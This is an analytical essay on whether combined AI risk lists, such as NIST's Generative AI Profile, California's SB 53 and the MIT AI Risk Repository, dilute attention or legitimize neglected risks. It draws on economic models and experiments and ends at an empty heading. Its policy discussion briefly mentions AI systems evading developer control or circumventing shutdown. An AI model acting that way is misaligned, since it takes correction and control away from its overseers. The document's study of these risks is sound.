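# Whether Combined AI Risk Lists Dilute Attention or Legitimize Neglected Risks

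## What combined AI risk lists are and what is claimed about them

A combined risk list is a single framework that names both present harms and catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Present harms are those already documented, such as discrimination, privacy breaches and false content. Catastrophic risks are possible harms on a very large scale, such as weapons attacks or AI systems that escape human control. Standards agencies, legislatures, companies and academics all write lists of AI risks, and many of these lists include both kinds.

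People disagree about whether risk lists should combine catastrophic risks with present harms. The dilution claim is that adding items to a list reduces the attention or effort given to the most important ones. The legitimation claim is that a shared list gives catastrophic risks a recognised place in institutions, and present harms a route to enforcement, that they would otherwise lack.

Three risks come up often in this argument. Algorithmic bias is systematic unfairness in an automated system's output, often because the system learned from records of past unfairness. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of Amazon's hiring algorithm, which marked down women because the historical data showed the company hiring mostly men. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials.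 The risk is that an AI model will help someone make or use them. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

### Twelve risks in alphabetical order

The Generative AI Profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is a combined list from an official body. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's standards agency. It had published a general framework for managing AI risk in January 2023, and the profile applies that framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, video and the like. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the agency to write it. Organisations use it voluntarily. The profile names twelve risks:

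- CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or design help for such weapons.
- Confabulation: false content that a system states with confidence, better known as hallucination.
- Dangerous, violent or hateful content: threats, incitement, and recommendations to self-harm or break the law.
- Data privacy: leaks, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal data.
- Environmental impacts: the heavy use of computing resources to train and run models, and the damage to ecosystems that follows.
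- Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
- Human-AI configuration: bad arrangements between people and systems, including over-reliance, emotional entanglement and unwarranted aversion.
- Information integrity: cheaper production of misinformation and disinformation.
- Information security: easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves.
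- Intellectual property: unlicensed copying, plagiarism and exposure of trade secrets.
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content: synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults who did not consent.
- Value chain and component integration: outside data, models and software that nobody has properly vetted or can trace.

NIST lists the twelve risks alphabetically, which puts CBRN weapons first, and does not rank them. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. It suggests that organisations may want to allocate resources accordingly, but leaves them to weigh the risks themselves.

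Most of the document is tables of suggested actions, each with its own code and tags for the risks it addresses. Counting each code once, the final text has 212 actions: 58 under "Govern" (policies and responsibilities), 39 under "Map" (working out the context and possible impacts), 72 under "Measure" and 43 under "Manage". The most common tag is information integrity, on about 70 actions. Harmful bias is on 57, CBRN on 31 and environmental impacts on only four. Fourteen actions carry both the bias and CBRN tags, so nearly half of the actions NIST suggests against weapons risk also address bias.

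Those numbers count actions, regardless of how much each would cost. Writing terms of service counts as one action, and so does drawing up a plan, before developing a highly capable model, to test periodically whether it could misuse CBRN information or offensive cyber capabilities. The testing would cost far more than the terms of service. The totals also reflect NIST's reliance on a public working group that covered only four topics: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (records of where content came from). Provenance accounts for much of the information integrity total.

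Loss of control is not one of the twelve headings, probably because NIST says near the start of the profile that it covered risks with some empirical evidence behind them in 2024 and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. NIST did not apply this rule very strictly, since it gave a heading to CBRN, a risk it placed partly in the future. It cited studies in which the models of that time gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine gave. Developers have long since replaced those models.

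Parts of the loss-of-control problem appear elsewhere in the tables. One action, which NIST tagged under information security and the value chain, is to establish protocols that ensure an organisation can deactivate a system when necessary. Four more, tagged under information security or human-AI configuration, cover the criteria for deactivation and the related communication, escalation and repair. Another is to plan how to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. A company that completed all these actions would have a way to shut a system down and a procedure for doing so, but no heading would prompt it to ask whether the system might circumvent the shutdown.

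### A catalogue and a statute

Other lists serve other purposes, and length means something different in each. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain the AI Risk Repository, a database that catalogues other people's lists. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest exact count, 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 categories from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

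The compilers sort these entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines. The subdomains include unfair discrimination; the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; and AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. The last is close to loss of control, and the NIST profile has no separate category for it. People use the repository to look things up, and nobody has to comply with its 1,725 items, so its length is poor evidence that long lists spread effort thin.

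The repository is more useful for showing how common combined lists are. An earlier edition of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), based on 65 documents, found that 63% of them covered unfair discrimination, 57% covered cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and 48% covered AI pursuing its own goals. At least a fifth of the documents must therefore have covered both of the first two categories. The average document covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 19. The database has grown since, so the percentages may have changed, but the typical document in that edition covered several kinds of risk and left out most of the others.

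At the other extreme, California's SB 53, a September 2025 law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), singles out a few grave dangers. The EU's Code of Practice does the same, requiring its signatories to always assess four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

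Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and privacy. A hiring model that turned away a million women would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, because rejecting applicants is not one of the actions the definition lists.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. Violations can bring civil penalties. California's legislature writes statutes while NIST writes voluntary guidance, which would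 be enough to explain why only SB 53 binds companies. The contrast therefore doesn't show that short lists are more enforceable than long ones.

### The same fear on both sides

Two groups that otherwise largely disagree both worry that combined lists dilute attention. People who work on discrimination and privacy fear that catastrophic risks will take up the attention and money, while people who worry about catastrophe fear that institutions will focus on present harms and put off catastrophic risks indefinitely.

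Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* that doomsday talk draws too much attention away from present harms, asking, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" They say misinformation and privacy hazards look trivial beside human annihilation, and that investors pay philosophers to study hypothetical threats while people living now continue to suffer from biased systems.

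In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They give no comparable figure for work on present harms, so the sum cannot show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias.

Their stronger argument is about how analysts compare risks. If an analyst multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by the value of every future generation, the result outweighs any harm that affects only people alive today, and the calculation leaves out rights such as dignity and autonomy. Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They say this fails once people adopt a framework that treats extinction as categorically more important, because that framework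 will always override other concerns. This is a serious objection to setting priorities that way, but it is less clear how far it applies to a list like NIST's, which assigns no weights.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, disagrees with a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

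Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude comparison for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats that rate as an upper bound on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the species, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to set the concern aside. Price anticipates the objection that this rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a big enough disaster, and he replies that the probabilities people actually claim for AI are far from tiny.

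Price criticises a journal for dismissing catastrophic risk and does not discuss lists. Of the writers covered here, he most fears that catastrophic risk will be neglected, but he still wants a community that works on both catastrophic risk and other AI risks, partly because specialising in one kind would waste scarce time and money.

### The case for treating them together

Tokson and colleagues, who are law professors, make the political version of that case. They think efforts to address the two kinds of risk mostly support each other. Rules against present harms give lawmakers a statute to amend later, which is easier than writing a new one. Fear of catastrophe brings momentum and money, and it can win over people who would not normally care about discrimination or privacy. Their example of a measure that addresses both kinds of risk is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to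 make a model misbehave. It can reveal toxic output, how easy the model is to manipulate, and how much dangerous information it contains.

The article makes an argument and presents no data. It relies heavily on the assertion that the hard step is getting AI risk onto the policy agenda and that infighting makes this step harder. If so, a broad list helps advocates for every risk on it. But an agency that already has a mandate must divide a fixed number of staff among the items. Tokson and colleagues see little reason to think that work on one category of risk would impede work on another, but they do not test this against any actual budget. Their view and the dilution claim could both be right, at different stages of a policy.

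Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue instead that present harms and extinction risk have the same root causes. Both had helped with a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, and the objection they heard most often was that it distracted from present harms. The first shared cause they name is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. A US health system, for example, wanted to allocate care according to need, but its algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. The second cause is competitive pressure combined with weak accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with automated risk profiles in the name of efficiency, wrongly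 accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty by demanding the money back.

From this diagnosis, Brauner and Chan derive four measures that would address both ongoing harms and extinction risk: democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI laboratories, human oversight of critical decisions, and more funding for safety and social research relative to capabilities. They also concede that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk. Problems that share a cause can still need separate fixes. For example, a hospital can correct its algorithm by choosing a better measure of need, but this would not show whether a chatbot can help build a pathogen. An audit regime could cover both problems, but only if the auditors test for each.

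Much of this literature is about which risks matter more, which is a separate question from whether they belong on one list. Someone who believes extinction outweighs every other concern could still want discrimination on the list because it brings allies and working regulators, while someone who thinks bias is the most urgent problem could prefer a separate law for it, where nothing competes for the regulator's time. The distraction objection arose in response to the 2023 statement, which mentioned no present harms. It is therefore an objection to discussing extinction alone and, if anything, a reason to try a combined list.

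### Five claims that evidence could test

The dilution claim combines three separate mechanisms. One is that readers may judge a grave risk less severe when it is listed with milder ones. An experiment could test this by describing bioweapons alone to some people, chosen at random, and bioweapons together with copyright and energy use to others. If the claim is right, people who saw the longer list would rate the danger of bioweapons lower or offer less to prevent it. Jecker and colleagues fear instead that the grave risk makes the milder ones seem minor. Both effects could occur at once, so a good experiment would ask about each risk separately as well as about the whole list, and would include people who read only about the milder harms.

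Organisations may also shift effort towards whatever is easiest to complete. A company facing a dozen headings can write an acceptable-use policy in a week and leave the difficult weapons tests for next year. The extreme case is symbolic compliance, where a company produces the required documents without changing the conduct they describe. Detecting the shift would require comparing the same organisation's staff hours, spending and completed tests for the hardest items before and after its list grew. The dilution claim holds only if effort on the important items falls, or at least ends up below what a comparable organisation with a shorter list devotes to them. A smaller share of the budget is not enough to show this. If the safety budget doubles and the weapons team's share falls from half to a third, the team still has a third more money than before.

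The remaining mechanism affects drafters, who may settle on whatever nobody opposes. If so, successive drafts and the comments on them would show that items that drew objections became optional or vague, or disappeared, while uncontroversial ones survived. A finished text is not enough evidence, since NIST's omission of loss of control, for example, fits this explanation and the agency's stated rule about evidence equally well. The mechanism could also work against either camp, because opponents might attack loss of control as science fiction in one negotiation and discrimination as politics in another.

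The argument that combined lists legitimize neglected risks makes two claims, which need different evidence. One is that listing gives catastrophic risks standing, meaning recognition in the form of staff, budget, tests or legal duties, not just a heading in a document. Evidence for this would be an agency or company hiring people for CBRN or loss-of-control work after the risk appeared on its list, preferably compared with a similar institution that had no such list and did not hire. Even then, the listing may not have caused the hiring, because an institution that already takes a risk seriously is more likely to list it.

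The other claim is that listing present harms creates duties, reports or penalties that a regulator can use to act on them. If this is true, there should be cases in which a regulator used a combined framework to stop discrimination or a privacy breach that it could not have reached under older law. Neither of the two American documents could supply such a case by itself, because the NIST profile covers bias at length but imposes no penalties, and SB 53, which does have penalties, leaves bias out.

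## Theory: when one list divides effort and when it builds support

The dilution claim is partly about how people divide their effort, and economists have a standard model of that. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer (the principal) who gives a worker (the agent) several tasks but can measure only some of them well. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

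Standard models had a single task, so pay could only affect how hard someone worked. With several tasks, pay also affects how they divide their attention. For a combined risk list, the agent is a company or an agency, and its tasks are dealing with each of the risks. The reward is whatever it gains from that work, such as passing an audit or avoiding a fine.

### A worked example with two tasks

In the full model, the agent receives a fixed sum plus a commission on each measured result, and the measurements contain random error. A simpler version leaves out the error and keeps the division of effort. Suppose a company chooses e1, its effort on bias testing, and e2, its effort on weapons testing, to maximise

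b1·e1 + b2·e2 − ½(e1² + e2²) − k·e1·e2

The rewards per unit of effort are b1 and b2. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If k is positive, work on one makes the other harder, perhaps because both need the same few engineers. If k is negative, work on one makes the other easier, perhaps because the same test equipment serves both.

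The company adds effort on each task until the extra reward equals the extra cost, which means b1 = e1 + k·e2 and b2 = e2 + k·e1. Solving the two equations gives

e1 = (b1 − k·b2) / (1 − k²) and e2 = (b2 − k·b1) / (1 − k²)

If either formula gives a negative number, the company drops that task and works on the other as if it were alone.

Now let b1 = 1 and b2 = 0.5, because the regulator can check bias tests more reliably than weapons tests. (The roles could just as well be the other way round.) A company with only weapons testing on its list would put in 0.5, whatever the value of k. Adding bias testing changes that as follows:

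| k | Bias testing (e1) | Weapons testing (e2) | Change in weapons testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.26 | 0.88 | up by about three quarters |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.22 | down by more than half |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | stops |

The list and the rewards are the same in every row, so k alone determines whether the longer list dilutes effort or helps. Weapons testing stops once k reaches 0.5, the ratio of the smaller reward to the larger. A single well-rewarded task can therefore crowd out a poorly rewarded one, and the length of the list matters less than one might expect.

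The parameter k measures how tasks interact in the agent's costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best commission depends on this interaction, and that interactions in the benefits to the principal have no similar effect. Brauner and Chan's argument that bias and extinction risk share root causes therefore doesn't settle the sign of k. Tokson and colleagues' example of red teaming is more relevant, provided that testing for both kinds of problem together costs less than testing for each separately. Experts have offered some opinions on how far safeguards overlap, but nobody has measured k for an AI company. It probably also changes over time, because a company with a fixed staff this quarter faces more competition between tasks than one that has a year to hire.

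### Weaker rewards, separate teams or a shorter list

The obvious remedy for a neglected task is to reward it more. With k at 0.6, the company resumes weapons testing once b2 rises above 0.6, and at b2 = 1 it puts 0.625 into each task. Holmstrom and Milgrom were more interested in cases where the principal can't do this because nobody can measure the neglected task. The principal can then only weaken the reward for the measured one. In the example, weapons testing resumes once b1 falls below about 0.83. At b1 = 0.5, the company puts 0.31 into each task, but its total effort drops from 1 to about 0.63.

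They also work out the best commission on the measured task when the other is unmeasurable. With the simple costs used here, it is

(B1 − k·B2) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − k²))

B1 and B2 are the values the principal gets from a little more effort on each task, r is the agent's aversion to risk, and σ² is the size of the measurement error. If B1 and B2 are both 1 and measurement is perfect, the best commission is 0.4 when k is 0.6, and 1.3 when k is −0.3. When the tasks help each other, the principal should pay more for the measured task than it is worth by itself, because more effort on it also leads to more effort on the unmeasured task. When the tasks compete and the unmeasured one is valuable enough, the best commission is negative, meaning the principal should discourage the measured task.

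The extreme case is a home renovation. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without those qualities, and every hour spent on speed takes an hour from them, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom get this result by assuming that people will do a certain amount of work without incentives and will divide it however the employer asks.

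That assumption is harder to accept for a company under regulation. A regulator that dropped the penalties for biased systems to give engineers time for weapons tests would be relying on the company's goodwill both to reduce bias and to run the tests. It would also lose its power to enforce rules on bias, which is half of the benefit predicted by the legitimation claim.

Another remedy is to give the tasks to different agents. In the job-design part of the model, the principal should group the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the hardest into another. It can then offer strong rewards in the first job without drawing effort away from the second. This separation only helps if the tasks compete, as they do in the example with k at 0.6. There, two separate teams would do 1 unit of bias testing and 0.5 of weapons testing, while a single team would do 1 and 0. With k at −0.3,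 the tasks are complementary, and a single team would do 1.26 and 0.88, while two teams would still do only 1 and 0.5.

In this part, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the principal can group tasks in any way. They admit that this exaggerates what real employers can do, since an employer can't make one worker responsible for producing goods quickly and another for the care taken in making them. They also assume that all the activities compete for the same attention, which rules out complementary tasks.

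The principal can also forbid the competing task. In the model, employers restrict personal business at work most heavily where the main job is hard to measure, because they can't use pay to keep people on it. A short list like California's SB 53 resembles this remedy because it directs a developer's compliance work to a few grave dangers. The paper also gives a reason to be careful about inferring a risk's importance from such a list. The activity an employer bans can be worth more than one it permits, and is banned because people would spend too long on it.

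The paper's evidence comes from pay and employment. For example, electronics companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents when they found it hard to measure each person's sales. That fits the model, but employing salespeople is very different from complying with a list of AI risks.

### Agencies with too many goals

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) brings the model closer to regulation by treating US federal agencies as agents and Congress as their principal. Biber predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. Even an agency that isn't lazy or captured by industry, and wants exactly what Congress wants, will do this if Congress is unsure of the agency's motives and rewards the results it can see.

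An agency could in principle avoid this problem by inventing better measures. Biber gives several reasons why agencies often don't. Some goals, such as the beauty of a landscape, are too subjective to measure. Others cost too much to measure. A researcher in the mid-1980s estimated that tracking yearly changes in the population of one major bird species in a single national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Agencies also pay less than private employers, so they use a clear mission to attract staff, and people who joined for that mission have little reason to develop ways of measuring other goals.

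His main case is the US Forest Service. Congress originally told it to protect watersheds and produce timber. In 1960 Congress added recreation, grazing, wildlife and fish, and in 1976 it added more explicit duties to protect soil, scenery and the diversity of species. The Service still increased timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s. It was also slow to collect information about the spotted owl, which depended on the old forests the Service was allowing companies to log.

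Measurability is only one possible explanation. Congressional appropriations committees and the Reagan administration both pushed for more timber, and timber sales brought in a significant part of the Service's budget. In terms of the worked example, b1 was high for several reasons. Biber acknowledges the political pressure but argues that the Service's own professional culture mattered too.

The Forest Service changed substantially in the late 1980s and 1990s, after its workforce had become more varied and environmental groups had sued under the Endangered Species Act. Wildlife had been on the Service's list since 1960, but it took roughly three decades and lawsuits from outsiders for it to become much of a priority.

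Biber sets out five remedies, each with a cost:

- Congress can take the decision back. The Wilderness Act of 1964 did this by reserving to Congress the power to create or abolish wilderness areas. Each change now needs a statute, which uses up the time that delegation was meant to save.
- Congress can split the agency, as it did when it separated nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power. This works badly when the goals share the same ground. Separate agencies for logging, grazing and recreation in one forest would need a coordinator, who would then face the original conflict.
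- Congress can try to change the agency's culture. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, makes agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before they act. An agency can put the people who do this in a side office or hire consultants to write the studies.
- Another agency can act as a lobbyist. In 1986 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams, to take comments from fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. The commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, but an agency in its position remains free to ignore such advice.
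- Another agency can act as a regulator, with the power to block decisions. The Fish and Wildlife Service has a power of this kind over projects that threaten endangered species, and citizens can sue if it is lax. Biber considers this the most effective remedy, but the reviews and lawsuits can be slow and expensive.

NEPA shows how a new item on a combined list might gain standing. To write the environmental studies it required, agencies had to hire biologists and other specialists, and Biber thinks these hires may have mattered more than the studies. Over time, the new staff could change an agency's priorities. A combined AI list could work the same way if an agency with a background in discrimination law had to hire people who understand weapons or loss of control, or if an agency with a background in those risks had to hire people who understand discrimination.

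The evidence that NEPA achieved this is mixed. The law often led to small changes that cost projects little, and it seldom altered agencies' basic priorities. It did more where courts, Congress or the public were pressing the agency to change. Researchers can't say how agencies would have behaved without it, since it applied to all of them.

Splitting the work may be difficult in AI for the same reason it is in a forest. The people who reduce a model's bias and the people who remove its knowledge of weapons are changing the same model, so someone has to decide what happens when their changes conflict.

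### Simulated firms with up to eight goals

Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, build on that difficulty by objecting that Holmstrom and Milgrom match each activity to one goal, when a single decision usually affects several. A teacher who encourages class discussion may help students to think and also derail the lesson. In AI, deleting users' conversations protects privacy but destroys evidence that someone was asking for help with a weapon. An employer can't sort decisions like these into easy and hard jobs. Ethiraj and Levinthal also doubt that people can add up gains and losses on very different goals, since psychologists have found that people struggle to do this even across categories of their own spending.

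They therefore simulated firms whose managers didn't make trade-offs between goals. Each firm had 24 yes-or-no decisions, spread over four departments. For each goal, they gave the yes and the no of every decision random scores between 0 and 1, so the goals were almost unrelated. In each period the firm tried reversing one decision and kept the change only if no goal got worse. Each run lasted 250 periods, and they averaged the results of 250 runs.

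A firm with one goal raised its score from about 0.5 to about 0.66. With two goals, its average score across both reached only about 0.58, and with eight goals it made no progress.

Simple arithmetic explains this. In a firm whose decisions don't affect each other, a change has a 1 in 2 chance of improving a single goal, a 1 in 4 chance of improving two unrelated goals together, and a 1 in 256 chance of improving eight. Successful changes raise each score by an average of ⅓, so the final score should be about 0.5 + ⅓ × ½ᴳ for G goals, which gives 0.67 for one goal, 0.58 for two and 0.50 for eight. Ethiraj and Levinthal also simulated firms whose decisions did affect each other, and these too got stuck when they had eight goals.

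Three strategies got the firms moving again, even though the researchers still scored them on every goal:

- The whole firm pursued one goal and ignored the rest.
- Each department pursued only one or two of the goals.
- The whole firm pursued one goal at a time and switched at intervals, every 63 periods with four goals or every 32 with eight. Scores fell sharply at the first switch, because the firm was undoing some of its earlier gains.

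Two features of the simulation weaken its support for short lists. First, the freeze comes from the rule that no goal may get worse, and a company that accepts a slightly less helpful chatbot in exchange for a much safer one isn't following that rule. Second, the simulation averages the goals with equal weight, so a firm could ignore seven goals and still get a better score. That may be reasonable for goals like sales growth and customer satisfaction, but a better average doesn't make up for ignoring a goal like preventing a bioweapons attack.

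In the multitask model, a company with a longer list does more of whatever earns the best reward and neglects the rest, whereas in the simulation it stops changing anything. A researcher could tell these apart by comparing a company's records from before and after its list grew.

Later research on firms focuses more on how they are organised. *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, from the University of Texas's McCombs business school, reports that firms with frequent face-to-face coordination or performance-based pay cope better with several goals, while firms that rely on information technology for coordination cope worse. It advises companies with both economic and social aims to combine the work when one activity serves both, and to split it when the aims need separate activities and different skills. This criterion is close to the sign of k. The finding about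 pay fits poorly with the fixed wages in the renovation example, though firms that use performance pay may be the ones whose goals are easier to measure.

### Trading votes

All of this concerns what happens after a list exists. The legitimation claim is also that a combined list can win political support that its items could not win separately. The relevant theory is vote trading, or logrolling, in which I vote for your proposal if you vote for mine. It works when people care much more about some proposals than others.

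Suppose that three blocs of equal size are voting on a rule against biased AI and a rule against catastrophic AI risks. The numbers show how much each bloc would gain or lose, compared with having no rule:

| Bloc | Bias rule | Catastrophe rule | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias bloc | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Catastrophe bloc | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| No-rules bloc | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The bias rule and the catastrophe rule would each lose two to one separately, but as a package they win two to one. The −1 that each of the first two blocs assigns to the other's rule could stand for the dilution they fear, such as a regulator with less time for their own concern. If that fear were strong enough to turn −1 into −4, both blocs would value the package below zero and the trade would fail. How much support a combined list can attract therefore depends partly on whether its supporters believe the dilution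 claim.

Here the package also produces a net gain of 2 across the three blocs, but vote trading doesn't guarantee one. If every −1 in the table were −2, the package would be worth +1, +1 and −4 to the blocs. It would still pass, but with a net loss of 2.

The deal is also fragile. Suppose the no-rules bloc proposes an amendment that removes the catastrophe rule. The bias bloc would then get +3 instead of +2, and the no-rules bloc would lose 1 instead of 2, so both would vote for the amendment. But the catastrophe bloc would then join the no-rules bloc to defeat the bias rule, which would be all that remained of the package. The package survives only if the bias bloc anticipates this or the procedure doesn't allow amendments. Drafting procedures usually allow them, so a combined list can easily lose the items that attracted some of its supporters.

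The package would no longer pass if the no-rules bloc had a veto, because that bloc would lose 2. With these numbers, each rule would also have failed separately. But suppose the no-rules bloc comes to value the bias rule at +1 and the catastrophe rule at −3. The bias rule could then pass by itself, with two votes and no veto. The combined package would still be worth −2 to the no-rules bloc and would fail, so the bias bloc would lose a law it could have had if the rules were separate.

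Negotiators who need everyone's consent can also add issues until each party gains from the deal overall, which political scientists call issue linkage. In the original table, the two blocs that want rules together gain 4 and the no-rules bloc loses 2. The two blocs could win its consent by conceding something it values at more than 2, such as exemptions for small companies, as long as they lose less than 4 from the concession. Such concessions make the list even longer or its duties weaker.

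The theory assumes that the blocs know what they want, that they keep their promises, and that the procedure lets them vote on a package. To show that an AI law passed this way, a researcher would need evidence that each part lacked the votes to pass alone and that some members supported the whole because of one part. The passage of a broad law isn't enough, since each part may have been popular on its own. The theory also covers only the vote, and the question of k comes back once an agency has to carry out the package.

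### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

In a vote trade, each side accepts something it dislikes. Agreement is easier if both sides want the same measure for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to the divide between people who work on near-term and long-term problems with AI. It recommends such agreements where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

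One of their examples is a norm that researchers should think about misuse before they publish. Some people would support it because they worry about criminals or misinformation, and others because they worry about the open development of very advanced systems. Another example is limits on AI that manipulates or watches people, which would protect citizens' autonomy now and might also stop a future government from locking in its values indefinitely. In the voting example, such a measure would be worth about +2 to both blocs, and neither would have to give anything up.

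Stix and Maas assume that a community has considerably more influence on policy when it presents a united front. They support this with three historical cases. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for work with recombinant DNA. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of technical and social scientists united against missile defences and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them. In 2003, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly and arguably lost a chance to influence policy.

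These are reasonable illustrations, but three chosen cases can't show that unity caused the successes. They also provide little evidence about combined lists, because the opponents of missile defence agreed on a specific policy towards one type of weapon, which is closer to a short list than to NIST's twelve headings.

Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can break down when circumstances change and the two sides' reasons no longer support the same policy. An agreement can also end a debate too early, when further argument might have led both sides to a better policy. They consider agreement on vague principles the worst outcome. A company either carries out the safety tests named in a certification scheme or doesn't, whereas nearly everyone can endorse "responsible AI development" without changing what they do.

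Combined risk lists are especially prone to that last problem. Two groups can agree that bias and loss of control both belong on a list without agreeing on a single test for either. Their agreement is useful in practice only if it extends to the measures under each heading. A researcher could check this by asking each group which specific duties it would support, and whether it would still support those duties if they did nothing about the other group's concern.

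## Experiments: how people respond to mixed risks

The closest experimental evidence on mixed lists of risks comes from drug advertising. In the United States, television and radio advertisements that make claims for a prescription drug must state its major risks. Companies usually list side effects ranging from strokes and suicidal thoughts to headaches and dry mouth. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, suspected that the minor side effects made the drugs sound safer. They ran six experiments with 3,059 people in the US, giving some the complete list of side effects and others only the major ones.

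In the first experiment, 804 people listened to a real commercial for Cymbalta, a drug for depression. Half heard all 78 seconds, and the other half heard a version without the three seconds that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Everyone then rated how serious and how harmful the side effects were, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.43 after the complete commercial and 5.62 after the shorter one.

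Psychologists often express a gap like this as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Here d was 0.17, a small effect, but the researchers had cut less than 4% of the commercial.

People who heard the complete commercial correctly recalled more of the major side effects than people who heard the shorter version (3.18 on average against 2.78), which makes inattention to the longer list an unlikely explanation. It isn't clear why three extra items would improve memory of the rest. Among people who heard the shorter version, those who remembered more major effects also rated the drug as more dangerous, but remembering more made almost no difference to the ratings of people who heard the complete version.

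The effect appeared again with other drugs and formats:

| Drug and format | People | Severity, complete list | Severity, major effects only | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta (depression), audio commercial | 804 | 5.43 | 5.62 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta (insomnia), print advertisement | 400 | 4.09 | 4.41 | 0.25 |
| Abilify (depression), one-page fact box | 399 | 5.33 | 5.74 | 0.37 |
| Concerta (attention deficit disorder), advertisement text | 452 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.30 |
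| Xylopinol (an invented insomnia drug), short description | 400 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.33 |

Sivanathan and Kakkar pooled all six experiments, including the one in a supplement, and found a d of 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw only the major effects would give a higher severity rating than a randomly chosen person who also saw the minor ones about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The order of the items doesn't seem to explain this result, since a separate test found no significant difference between listing the minor effects first and listing them last.

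The researchers also measured the drug's appeal by asking how likely people would be to buy it, how well they thought it would work and what it should cost. They found no direct effect of the longer list on appeal, but they did find an indirect link. The longer list lowered severity ratings, and people who gave lower ratings found the drug more attractive. From this they concluded that listing minor side effects makes a drug easier to sell.

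That conclusion goes too far. The researchers could randomly assign the lists but not the severity ratings, and someone who already liked the sound of a drug may have rated its side effects as milder for that reason. The dilution claim is ultimately about what people do, and this experiment found a change in judgment but no detectable change in what people said they would buy.

### Averaging instead of adding

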